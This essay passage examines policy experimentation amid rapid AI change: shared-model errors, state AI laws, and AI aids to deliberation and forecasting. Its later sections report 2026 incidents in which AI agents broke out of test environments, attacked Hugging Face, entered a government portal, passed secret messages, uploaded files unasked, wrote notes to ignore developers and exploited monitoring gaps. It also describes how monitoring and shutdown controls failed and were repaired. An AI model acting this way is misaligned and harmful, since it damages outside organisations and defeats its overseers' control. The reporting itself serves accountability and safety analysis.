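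Kim and colleagues then used 20 models to rate real CVs against real job advertisements, and simulated a market in which every firm was filling the same kind of job and interviewed its top quarter of applicants. If all the firms used one model, three-quarters of applicants would get no interview anywhere, however many firms there were. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3 per cent would get no interview. When each firm used a model picked at random, about 20 per cent got no interview. Some of these people were presumably unqualified, so the figure does not measure unfairness, but it means that someone one model wrongly rejects has a worse chance with the next employer than the number of different models would suggest.

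A request for policy advice is more like an essay question than a multiple-choice test. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues (2025) collected real open-ended requests to chatbots and argued that models repeat themselves and give answers similar to one another's. In their best-known example, a request for a metaphor about time, they thought the answers fell into just two groups.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, re-examined the example and found more than two groups. They also criticised *Artificial Hivemind* for comparing answers to the same request with answers to unrelated requests. Two essays on rent control will resemble each other more than either resembles a soup recipe, whoever wrote them. Some of the similarity remained under a stricter comparison, but much of it disappeared. Schaeffer and colleagues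 leave open whether the hivemind is real.

Kim and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett, which found that different models' answers to creative tasks were much more alike than people's answers were. If the same is true of policy advice, officials who replaced their own first ideas with a model's would propose a narrower range of reforms.

None of these studies followed governments or firms to see whether those that used the same model went on to choose more similar policies. Kim and colleagues come closest, but their firms are simulated. A direct test would compare, say, the housing plans of councils that adopted a given model with those of councils that did not, both before and after adoption. The earlier plans matter because councils already copy one another and hire the same consultants, so their plans could be similar without the model's influence. Until researchers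 do this, the claim that shared models make policies more alike is a plausible inference from how the models respond in tests.

### Varied advice and local versions

One objection is that a single model can give many different answers. Schaeffer and colleagues support this with their finding that changing the prompt reliably raised the measured variety of answers. But in a 2024 study that Kim and colleagues discuss, Fan Wu and colleagues found that one model's computer code varied less than the code it was trained on, and that changing prompts and settings did not fix this.

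Even if prompting can get varied plans from a shared model, someone has to ask for variety. A ministry could request ten different designs for a retraining scheme and try each in a different region, which would be a better experiment than most governments run now. But if a hundred town councils each ask an ordinary question and take the first answer, they may get much the same plan. Rapid change would make this more common, because officials with less time are more likely to take the first answer.

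Varied proposals are also not enough if one model judges all the results. Kim and colleagues had some models mark the answers of others. The markers gave too much credit to models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, because they marked shared mistakes as correct. A government that used one model both to design a reform and to evaluate it might make the same error. Takahashi (2026) argues in *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others*, a purely theoretical paper, that people with different outlooks detect errors that no single outlook can. If so, people who did not use the model should judge at least some of the trials.

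A second objection is that anyone can download an open model and adapt it to local needs. The evidence on errors is discouraging, because the 349 models in Kim and colleagues' larger collection were open, and many were variants of a few originals. In the smaller collection, two models from Meta's Llama family, one of which could also process images, gave the same wrong answer 97 per cent of the time. Training a model on a town's by-laws and past decisions would teach it local facts, but would probably not correct most of its general mistakes.

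A town that runs its own copy of an AI model can keep one version until a trial ends, or return to an earlier one, without the supplier's agreement. So open models may do more to make local experiments reliable and reversible than to make them different from one another.

### State laws and federal pre-emption

In the United States, the number of places that can try different AI rules depends on Congress, because a national law can override state laws on the same subject (federal pre-emption). In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years, but in July the Senate removed the measure by 99 votes to 1. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, though such an order cannot itself repeal a state law.

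A year later the dispute was about whether a federal law with safety rules should also override state laws. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei of Anthropic, who wants any federal bill to be "primarily a floor" that states may exceed in most areas. Amodei had publicly opposed the 2025 attempt to override state laws, which offered no national rules in exchange. He also wants people to remain able to sue companies for careless harm under existing law, even if the companies have obeyed every AI rule.

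Supporters of overriding state laws argue that fifty sets of rules are expensive to follow, particularly for small companies, and that one big state can set policy for the whole country. Their second point is strongest for the most advanced models. A developer sells the same model everywhere, so if Illinois requires an audit, people in Texas benefit too, and nobody can learn the audit's effect by comparing the two states. Congress can still learn from Illinois whether qualified auditors exist and how much they charge.

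State laws on the use of AI make much better experiments. If one state limits AI tutors in primary schools and another does not, researchers can compare their pupils. They can make similar comparisons for rules on hiring tools or chatbots for children.

Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, would divide the powers the other way. He would accept federal law overriding the states on ordinary questions such as deepfakes, content labels and child safety, but he wants states free to respond to the most advanced models as they see fit. His concern is protecting people if Congress does too little, and a state law can help with that even if nobody can measure its effect. Someone concerned mainly with learning from state laws would protect the ones he is willing to give up. A federal floor of the kind Amodei describes would allow both kinds of state law.

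A national floor still lets states experiment only with stricter rules, so no state can drop a national requirement to test whether it is useful. In the early 1990s the US federal government allowed such tests in welfare policy by letting states depart from national rules if they evaluated the results, usually by randomly assigning some families to stay under the old rules. Congress could grant exemptions from parts of an AI law on the same terms, at least for uses whose harms would stay within the state.

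## Experiments on using AI to speed up deliberation and policy testing

States that try different rules still have to wait for the rules to work. A common reply is that AI would shorten this wait, because the systems that speed up change would also help governments notice harm, choose a remedy and agree on it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by MacAskill and Moorhouse, recommends building and testing AI tools for collective decisions before an intelligence explosion begins.

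Whether the reply is right depends on which stages of the correction cycle AI can shorten. If AI cuts a month of analysis to an hour but the other stages still take three years, the whole cycle is hardly any shorter.

### Detecting harm

AI can help people search records for signs of harm. Swedish researchers randomly assigned about 80,000 women attending breast screening to two groups. In one group, two radiologists read each scan, as usual. In the other, an AI system marked suspicious areas and decided which scans needed a second radiologist. According to the first results, in 2023, radiologists working with AI found 6.1 cancers per thousand women, compared with 5.1 in the other group, and did 44 per cent less reading.

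A ministry could use AI in a similar way on complaints, hospital admissions or benefit claims. But the screening trial had the advantage that every woman in it had already had a scan, whereas many social harms leave no record at first. An older applicant whom a hiring system wrongly rejects seldom learns why, so she is unlikely to complain.

Officials can sometimes avoid the wait by testing the AI system directly. They could send a hiring system ten thousand invented applications that differ only in the applicant's age, and learn the same day whether age affects its decisions. This works when one system harms one person at a time, but it would miss a harm that builds up across a whole economy, such as the loss of entry-level jobs.

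### Predicting what a remedy will do

Researchers now use language models to stand in for people in surveys. They give the model a description of a person, show it a policy message, and ask how that person would respond. By repeating this for thousands of described people, with and without the message, they can estimate the message's effect within hours.

Ashokkumar and colleagues, in *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, compared such estimates with the results of 70 survey experiments on about 119,000 Americans. OpenAI's GPT-4 predicted 469 effects about as accurately as people's pooled forecasts did. An earlier version, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, gave a correlation of 0.85 between predicted and real effects, where 1 would be a perfect match. The correlation stayed high for experiments that were unpublished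 when GPT-4's training data ended, so the model was not simply recalling the answers. It was lower for a second collection of 15 very large experiments, though still comparable to that of pooled expert forecasts.

GPT-4 was much better at ranking effects than at estimating their size. The economist Steve Bickley notes that it predicted effects about twice as large as the real ones. Suppose a government uses it to choose between two letters that encourage unemployed people to retrain, and it predicts enrolment gains of 8 and 4 percentage points. If the true gains are 4 and 2, the government will still pick the better letter. But if the scheme is worth its budget only when enrolment rises by at least 5 points, the government will fund it by mistake. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) describes the same weakness in a test on political headlines, where simulated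 readers showed whether an effect existed and its direction, but not reliably its size.

Predictions of what people will do are also weaker. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, gave three small language models the profiles of 59,508 people in 62 countries who had taken part in an experiment on climate change. The simulated answers resembled the real ones about as closely as those from simple statistical models fitted to human data. But the language models' estimates of the experiment's effects were off by about 9 points on a 100-point scale, compared with about 4 for the simple models.

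Their errors were largest for environmental action. Among real participants, belief in climate change and action on it were only weakly related, with a correlation of 0.11, but in GPT-4o-mini's simulated answers the correlation was 0.39. The model seems to have simulated people who do what they say they believe. When Li and Ji chose the instructions that made individual answers most realistic, Claude 3 Haiku's error on action rose from about 8 points to 44. Newer and larger models would probably do better, but a government testing a new policy could still check only whether the simulated people sound realistic, which in Li and Ji's study was a poor guide to whether the estimated effect was right.

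Predicting the results of experiments outside surveys is a harder test for language models. Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, reported 78 per cent accuracy in predicting the outcomes of 276 experiments in real settings. Predictions were less accurate on ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas, subjects on which a government would especially want warning of a mistake.

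More training might help. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained models on 2.9 million answers from 210 past experiments, and the best model's predictions in unseen studies matched people's answers 36 per cent more closely. But such a model, like Lindblom's official, relies on the record of similar cases, which becomes a worse guide when society changes rapidly. The researcher Anthis has warned that simulated people do not generalise well to new settings (Stanford, 2025).

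In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026) registered GPT-4.1's predictions for 22 new survey questions before anyone had answered them, so the model could not have seen the results. A ministry could copy this design by publishing a model's predictions on the day a policy starts and checking them against what happens, which follows Popper's rule of comparing expected and actual results.

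*Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* (Van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) proposes keeping the human participants and using AI predictions to make estimates from their answers more precise. A trial might then need fewer people, but it would not finish sooner if researchers had to follow each person for a year.

Some effects appear only once people live under a policy. For example, a model can simulate how workers would answer questions about wage insurance. But some employers might offer lower pay because they know the insurance will make up part of the difference, and they may think of this only after the scheme exists. This claim rests mainly on argument, though Li and Ji's results on behaviour give it some support.

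### AI forecasters and human forecasters

Governments could also ask AI to forecast outcomes, such as the unemployment rate a year after a reform. Researchers usually grade forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared error, so lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event a 70 per cent chance scores 0.09 if it happens, and someone who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25.

*Foresight Arena* (2026) reports older results from ForecastBench, a test of forecasting on real events in which lower scores are better. Superforecasters scored 0.096, while the best language model scored 0.122 when it could see a crowd's forecast and 0.136 when it could not. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites a 2025 projection that AI would match superforecasters around late 2026, with a 95 per cent interval from December 2025 to January 2028. The projection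 extended a straight line through past scores.

*Save 2050* (2026) says that AI forecasters now consistently beat the public, roughly match active human forecasters, and still trail the best professional teams. It is a position paper in favour of a worldwide prediction system, so its summary may be generous. Similarly, *AI World Cup 2026* (2026) reports that four AI agents with web access gave probabilities for every match of the 2026 football World Cup, and none had a better Brier score than the betting market.

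A high-quality AI forecast costs about a dollar, according to *Save 2050*, so a ministry could afford to ask about hundreds of possible side effects of a reform. The answers would be hard to check, though. If officials ask how five retraining schemes would turn out and then adopt one, they can never grade the forecasts for the other four. A model's good record on sports matches and elections also can't show that it is right about slow effects, such as those of AI tutors on children.

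### The Habermas Machine

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known experiments on using AI to help people reach agreement, reported in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. They built an AI mediator and named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought that people who deliberate under ideal conditions will reach agreement. The experiments involved 5,734 people in Britain.

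Groups of about five people each wrote a private opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted many possible group statements. A second model predicted how each member would rank them, and the system counted the predicted rankings as votes. Participants then ranked the leading drafts themselves and criticised the winner, and the system revised it.

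Tessler and colleagues compared the machine with human mediators by training one member of each of 75 groups to mediate and offering a bonus for statements the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56 per cent of the time. The human mediators were not professionals, and the comparison left out the round of criticism.

Deliberation with the machine also moved people closer together. In one set of groups, the share that reached unanimity rose from 23 to 39 per cent, while people in a separate experiment who only read one another's opinions moved no closer. The machine gave minority views at least proportional weight. Minorities made up 29 per cent of a divided group on average, and their views had 29 per cent of the weight in the first statements and 36 per cent after the criticisms.

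Tessler and colleagues then held a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the British population, who met for an hour a week over three weeks. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60 to 75 per cent, while opinions on Brexit did not change. The assembly had no expert witnesses or fact-finding stage, and the machine cannot check facts, so people can use it to agree quickly on a remedy that will not work.

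The machine produced a statement in seconds, while a human mediator needed several minutes. A round on one question still took about 15 minutes because people had to write, read, rank and criticise. *Habermolt* (2026) identifies this as the general limit of such systems, since AI speeds up the mediator but does not reduce the participants' work.

The slowest real consultations are slow for reasons other than the time it takes to summarise people's views. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes how the United States revised its rules for allocating donated kidneys. Patients, doctors and advocates argued over urgency and fairness to older people. After many rounds over twenty years, they produced a ten-variable formula that both doctors and patients praised. An AI mediator could have summarised each round overnight, but it could not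 have decided for them how much a younger patient's extra years of life should count against an older patient's need.

The 2026 paper also says that the experiments covered groups of no more than five. For a thousand residents, it proposes a hundred virtual tables of ten. The machine would merge the tables' statements in stages so that people could inspect each one. Without a process like this, people could not easily tell whether a statement drawn from a thousand opinions included some that the machine had made up.

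### Preparing people and winning their consent

AI can also help people prepare for a discussion. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, randomly assigned 1,173 Americans to talk for seven minutes with a chatbot that asked about their views, to write down their thoughts alone, or to watch an unrelated video. Participants then discussed a policy in groups of three. Discussions after the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations higher for quality than those after the video, which puts the average chatbot group above roughly 62 per cent of the video groups. The gain was clearest in groups whose members disagreed. The preparation improved the discussions but made the process seven minutes longer.

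People may be less willing to join a deliberation that uses AI. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, showed 1,850 Germans descriptions of tasks in a public deliberation, such as summarising arguments, and randomly varied whether a person or an AI system did each one. Respondents were less interested in joining when AI did the work, and they expected the deliberation to be worse. Participants in the Habermas Machine experiments preferred the algorithm's statements even though they knew an algorithm wrote them, but they had already agreed to take part.

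Jungherr and Rauchfleisch found that people's attitudes to AI affected whether they were willing to take part in deliberation that used it. If a government used AI to consult people about harms from AI, those who most distrust AI would be the most likely to stay away, and the government would most need to hear their complaints.

People who lose a vote also have to accept the result. For *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026), Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues used an AI interviewer to record people's experiences of work, and completed more than 90 interviews of 45 minutes in two days. In an experiment with 181 people, those who explored the recorded experiences thought the decisions were more legitimate, even though everyone saw decisions they had voted against. But the decisions were imaginary and had no effect on anyone's job or taxes.

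None of these experiments varied how long people had to get used to a decision, so they did not test the plausible claim that consent takes time. A controlled test did find that AI can make people less willing to take part.

Some researchers propose saving time by having AI representatives deliberate for people, as in *Habermolt*. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) reports that groups of AI models, standing in for human groups on the same task, made agreement look more common than it was. Assemblies of AI representatives might therefore finish sooner partly because they miss disagreements that would have continued among people. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports a related objection from the scholar Volpe, who argues that Habermas never meant deliberation to aim at consensus. For Popper's purposes,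 people who still object are useful because they may be the first to notice that a reform has failed.

### Carrying out a remedy

AI could help officials write and test a software change, such as a new formula for calculating a benefit, in days, but most remedies also need people. Twenty thousand British civil servants tried a Microsoft AI assistant in late 2024 and estimated that it saved them 26 minutes a day, about 6 per cent of their working time. A separate evaluation at the Department for Business and Trade found no strong evidence that the time saved made staff more productive. Neither study was a randomised experiment, and AI assistants have improved since.

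Much of the delay in carrying out a law arises outside the ministry, as it did with the late technical standards for the EU's AI Act. AI could draft a standard in an afternoon, but the companies, regulators and consumer groups affected by it would still want to argue about it.

### When AI judges AI

A government that used AI at every stage might lose the ability to notice when the AI was wrong. In Li and colleagues' experiment, for example, the same Google model ran the conversations and scored the discussions afterwards, so the chatbot may have encouraged people to write in ways the model rates highly. The researchers compared its scores with another Google model's and had people check 108 messages, which makes a large error less likely.

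The danger is greater because models tend to make the same mistakes. If one model wrongly predicts that a retraining scheme will help older workers, a similar model that summarises complaints about the scheme may treat those from older workers as exceptions. Bickley adds that companies can change or retire their models without notice, so other researchers may be unable to repeat an analysis that a government relied on.

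Researchers have measured shared errors and biased marking in tests, but the claim that a whole society could lose its independent check in this way is inferred from those results. Officials could still guard against it at little expense by having people who did not use the model read a random sample of the original complaints, and by running some trials with real participants even when the simulation looks convincing.

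### Which stages could shrink from years to weeks

In the cycle model, suppose a 36-month cycle consists of 12 months to detect a harm, 6 to choose a remedy, 10 to agree on it and 8 to carry it out. If AI cut the time needed to choose a remedy to two weeks and shortened each other stage by a third, the cycle would last about 20 months. If the harm doubled every four months, a society would still have time for only one complete cycle before the point of no return, though it would narrowly miss a second. But by the end of the first cycle, the harm would have grown to 35 times its original size, rather than 512 times.

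AI could plausibly cut the time needed to choose a remedy from years to weeks, at least when the options resemble things people have tried before. It could also bring similar time savings to searching existing records, drafting and summarising between rounds of consultation, and carrying out remedies that consist of software. When most people already accept that something is harmful, agreement can come within weeks even without an AI mediator, as the Illinois legislature's final votes showed.

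Nothing in the evidence suggests the same is true of disputes over what is fair, remedies that need newly trained inspectors, or harms that take years to become detectable. AI also cannot shorten the time it takes to see how a policy affects the people living under it.

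## How quickly AI developers found and corrected errors in 2026

AI developers should be able to correct errors faster than almost any other institution, because they log what their systems do, employ people who understand those systems, and can stop a training run without asking a legislature. In 2026, several developers found that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers during training or tests. The dates of these cases show how long it takes to find and correct an error when a single company controls most of the process.

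### The attack on Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. OpenAI had given the agents hacking tasks to measure how dangerous they could be, and had switched off its usual safeguards because it expected them to stay inside a sealed test environment. The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's machines and downloaded four private collections of code. METR, which investigated with the safety organisation Redwood Research, reported that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents joined the attack.

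Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, before anyone had traced it to OpenAI. According to *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026), OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, told Hugging Face the next day, and told the public on 21 July.

OpenAI could have acted much earlier. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that an internal team saw test agents reach the internet by 26 May, but the company let the tests continue.

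The agents' activity then crashed an internal service on 4 July. Exame's *'Deveríamos ter agido antes', diz OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI opened a security investigation the next day, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service. The rebuild also happened to erase the messages that the agents had been leaving for one another, against the rules of the test. Staff did not yet understand what the agents had been doing and resumed the tests. By 8 July the agents were exchanging messages again, and the attack began three days later.

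OpenAI's staff had therefore seen the problem twice without recognising it. In the cycle model, detection is a single event, but here people had to notice odd behaviour, understand what it meant, and persuade someone to stop the tests. Better alarms would have helped them only to notice the behaviour.

OpenAI did better with another model, built to work alone for long periods. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes how OpenAI let some employees use the model under close monitoring. The model behaved badly in ways that earlier tests had missed, so OpenAI suspended access, wrote new tests based on the failures, improved the model and its safeguards, and restored limited access. This is OpenAI's own account, but it is a good example of what Popper wanted, because the company kept the trial small, watched it and could end it. By contrast, OpenAI's monitoring at the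 time did not cover every run in which models used tools.

### Two pauses and a shelved release

After the July attack, OpenAI immediately halted research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It checked each kind of work before letting it resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, says the company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training that rewards a model for doing tasks successfully. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) called this the first time OpenAI had paused development over safety. The company kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August.

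OpenAI used the time to isolate its research systems and extend its monitoring. It aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. For the most serious alerts, staff were expected to pause the activity if they could not show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. OpenAI estimated that monitoring used about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it covered, so a competitor that skipped it would save a sizeable amount of computing power.

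On 20 September, 23 days after the largest run restarted, an agent in training escaped again. Its task was to find information about a person using a stored copy of the web. When its search tool returned irrelevant results, it found a way to consult a public chatbot. The monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the run continued for another two and a half hours, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the improvements OpenAI had made since July had proved insufficient.

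This time OpenAI paused all training and testing of its most capable models, along with any other use of them with tools. The company had written a safety case for the run, which is an evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough to operate. According to *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions* (2026), it had assumed that the model could not reach the internet and that monitors would catch it if it did. The model did reach the internet, but the monitors caught it. Because OpenAI had written down both assumptions in advance, as Popper would have advised, it could see which one had failed. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce a safety case before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run.

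OpenAI said that the second pause ended on 1 October, after 11 days. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes a 23 October statement in which the company explained that it had first set teams of its own AI agents to break out of its research systems. The agents found weaknesses in almost every service that still had some connection to the internet, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI repaired these weaknesses, but it also decided to train its most advanced models without live internet access until it had better safeguards. This removed the connections that had kept producing the gaps closed by earlier corrections.

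The exercise also uncovered a flaw in Brotli, a data-compression tool that much of the web relies on. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that Brotli's developers had fixed the cause in their source code in February. They had not released a new version because nobody knew the flaw was a security problem, so most users went without the fix for months.

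By 18 November OpenAI had built a central control that can stop research runs within 35 seconds of an order, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. It works on the computers that run the models, so research teams do not each have to build their own shutdown. If someone gives the order, the control should prevent a repeat of September's delay of two and a half hours.

OpenAI also withheld a finished model. On 28 September the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its permissions in internal tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) cites this as an example of taking more time to meet its safety standards. Mowshowitz noted that OpenAI had released a newer version, Astra 6.2, by late November.

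### What outsiders learned, and when

On 18 June, 23 days after OpenAI's staff first saw test agents on the internet, an OpenAI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of this on 10 September. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised for the company's models gaining access to Australian government sites and admitted that it had responded badly, according to The Geek's *OpenAI отключила прямой доступ к интернету для моделей на время обучения*.

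Some disclosures took longer. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes cases that OpenAI published on 16 September, the earliest of which dated from October 2025. In some, models uploaded files to public websites without asking the user. In another, an unreleased model wrote notes to itself that included instructions to ignore its developers.

At the same time, OpenAI announced that it would publish straightforward cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within twelve. It publicly reported the 20 September escape by the 25th, within the shorter limit. However, complex cases involving third parties can take longer, and an intrusion into a foreign government's health portal would probably be one of those. The people who most urgently need to know could therefore wait longest, unless OpenAI warned them privately first.

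Anthropic's record is similar. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during wrongly configured tests, the first in April. OpenAI had taken responsibility for the Hugging Face attack nine days earlier, and that admission may have prompted Anthropic to search its records or publish what it knew. Anthropic said on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. It disclosed a fourth incident within the next two weeks. In November it delayed pretraining, the first stage of building a new model. Meta also disclosed that its models had reached real organisations during tests, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

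The table gives the main intervals.

| From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI staff see test agents on the internet, 26 May | OpenAI halts such runs, about 20 July | 55 days |
| OpenAI starts repairing the crashed service, 5 July | Agents exchange messages again, 8 July | 3 days |
| Attack on Hugging Face begins, 11 July | OpenAI notices, 19 July | 8 days |
| Agent enters the Medicare portal, 18 June | Australian government learns of it, 10 September | 84 days |
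| First Anthropic breach, April | Anthropic discloses it, 30 July | 3 to 4 months |
| OpenAI restarts its largest run, 28 August | Another agent escapes, 20 September | 23 days |
| Monitors flag the escape, 20 September | OpenAI's run stops | 2.5 hours |
| OpenAI resumes training, 1 October | OpenAI announces this, 23 October | 22 days |

### Fast repairs and late news

On a favourable reading, trial and error worked. In May, OpenAI took 55 days to stop a kind of run that its own staff had seen go wrong, and in September it took two and a half hours. It made three rounds of corrections between early July and the start of October, while the EU took eight months just to postpone part of the AI Act. OpenAI's cycles were no longer than the three-month cycle that left time for many attempts in the cycle model.

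OpenAI also learned something useful from each failure. The September escape did far less damage than the July attack, but the two may not be comparable, because the September agent was looking up a person and had not been told to hack anything. OpenAI had changed its isolation, monitoring and training methods in the same few weeks, so it would have trouble telling which changes helped.

The record can also be read less favourably, because two rounds of repairs failed, one within three days and the other within about a month. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that OpenAI treated a deep problem as a routine one, and that patching each gap does little about models that keep looking for the next. OpenAI's own exercise partly supports him, because its agents found previously unknown flaws even after the August improvements.

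Many security experts think basic precautions would have prevented many of these incidents. If they are right, carelessness was more to blame than the speed of AI progress, and companies can fix it fairly easily. Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, blamed both, telling Fried and Sabin that the company's controls had been inadequate and that its models had improved faster than it expected. I find his explanation more convincing because basic precautions would have stopped the tests in May but would not have found flaws nobody yet knew about.

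The delays in telling outsiders are harder to excuse. Hugging Face learned who had attacked it when the company responsible told it, a week after the attack ended. Australia waited twelve weeks to be told. For 22 days after 1 October, OpenAI did not announce that it was training its most capable models again, so nobody outside the company could question whether the repairs were good enough. OpenAI had set the conditions for resuming and decided itself that it had met them. In a review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood had found several further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them it had fixed those that affected its production safeguards, but they had not checked the repairs when they published on 22 October.

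In November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. No court has yet tested that claim. OpenAI also agreed to let four outside organisations, including METR, examine its models and safeguards from within the company. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes this but says it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. One evaluator, Apollo Research, may publish unfavourable findings. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence, but not to drop a conclusion merely because it is unwelcome. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

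The engineering improved quickly, but public scrutiny improved much less. Popper's method needs both, because a company's own staff can judge whether a repair works but are poorly placed to judge whether the risk was worth taking. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, points out that European rules may not cover the model that did most of the damage, which OpenAI used only internally. If they don't, legislators would have to rely on what companies chose to publish.

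### Errors that nobody could contain

The eight-day delay in noticing the attack was bad but bearable because Hugging Face could replace its stolen credentials and rebuild its machines. If an agent had instead spread instructions for making a pathogen, or helped someone release one, OpenAI could have found and fixed the fault just as quickly, but that would not have undone the harm.

OpenAI could also shut the agents down in 35 seconds because they were running on its own computers. Once a company publishes a model that anyone can download, thousands of people may hold copies that the company cannot switch off.

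The table includes only incidents that somebody noticed, so it would omit any agent that hid successfully. The average lag for all errors is therefore probably longer than the measured lags. By late October, OpenAI's review of its models' past activity had led it to warn more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. METR and Redwood found a weakness that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said its own tests had found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors, but this does not rule out routes that would take more effort.

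METR thought the agents that attacked Hugging Face were mainly trying to work out how the test was scored. The agents had no evident reason to keep control of the machines after the test. Developers still have little evidence of how fast they would respond to an agent that resisted being shut out.

OpenAI's staff first saw agents on the internet 46 days before the July attack began, and a company that took such signs seriously could use that time to stop something worse. But a more dangerous failure might come without such signs. Goodin and Waldner's warning about thresholds applies here, because a developer that had corrected a dozen minor escapes would not know how close the next one was to a harm it could not undo.

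## Whether fast, large transitions force comprehensive planning

An AI developer can repair one research system and leave its others running. A government whose schools, courts, taxes and labour market were all changing at once might find that no single repair worked. Some people would conclude that it had to redesign society as a whole. The argument for this has four steps:

1. The changes that AI brings affect one another, so reformers cannot deal with them separately.
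2. Some of the decisions are irreversible, so reformers cannot learn by making mistakes.
3. The transition is too fast for reformers to solve one problem and then move on to the next.
4. A government must therefore design the new society as a whole.

The first three claims are partly true. The conclusion also depends on whether a single design would handle the same difficulties better.

### Linked problems and local optima

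Suppose a government is considering two policies for welfare claims. One lets an AI system decide the claims, and the other gives every refused claimant a hearing with an official within a week. On an invented scale of how well the service works, the present arrangement scores 5. The AI system alone scores 3, because nobody corrects its wrong refusals. The hearings alone also score 3, because they take officials away from processing claims and a backlog builds up. Together the two policies score 9, because the AI system gives officials time to hold the hearings.

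Reformers who tried each policy alone would see the service get worse and cancel the policy. They would conclude from two fair experiments that 5 was the best they could do.

Alexander (2024), in *We can work it out*, the closing chapter of his book on the open society, argues that piecemeal reform often gets stuck in this way. His image of a climber stranded on the nearest hilltop comes from the biologist Sewall Wright, who in 1932 pictured every possible set of genes as a place on a map and its fitness as the height of the land. Even reformers who adjust several policies at once will stop at a local optimum, where every small step leads down, if they accept only immediate improvements. Under Alexander's "multifaceted" engineering, they would choose a set of linked problems, work on them together, and accept that things may get worse for a while. He compares this to looking round a whole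 supermarket for the ingredients of one dish.

Alexander expects the objection that this is only a dispute over what counts as one problem. He replies that if defenders of piecemeal reform have to stretch the word "problem" very far to include such packages, they have conceded his point. He and Popper differ little on the size of reforms, since Popper set no fixed limit. They differ more over the period when things get worse. Someone who believes that things must get worse before they improve can excuse any failure as part of the transition. To guard against this, a government could announce in advance how far and for how long it expects the service to decline, and abandon the package if the decline is deeper or longer.

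### How many policies have to change together

Finding the right package takes more tests than judging one policy, but not necessarily many more. A government could randomly assign towns to four groups that get neither policy, the AI system, the hearings, or both, and observe the 9 directly.

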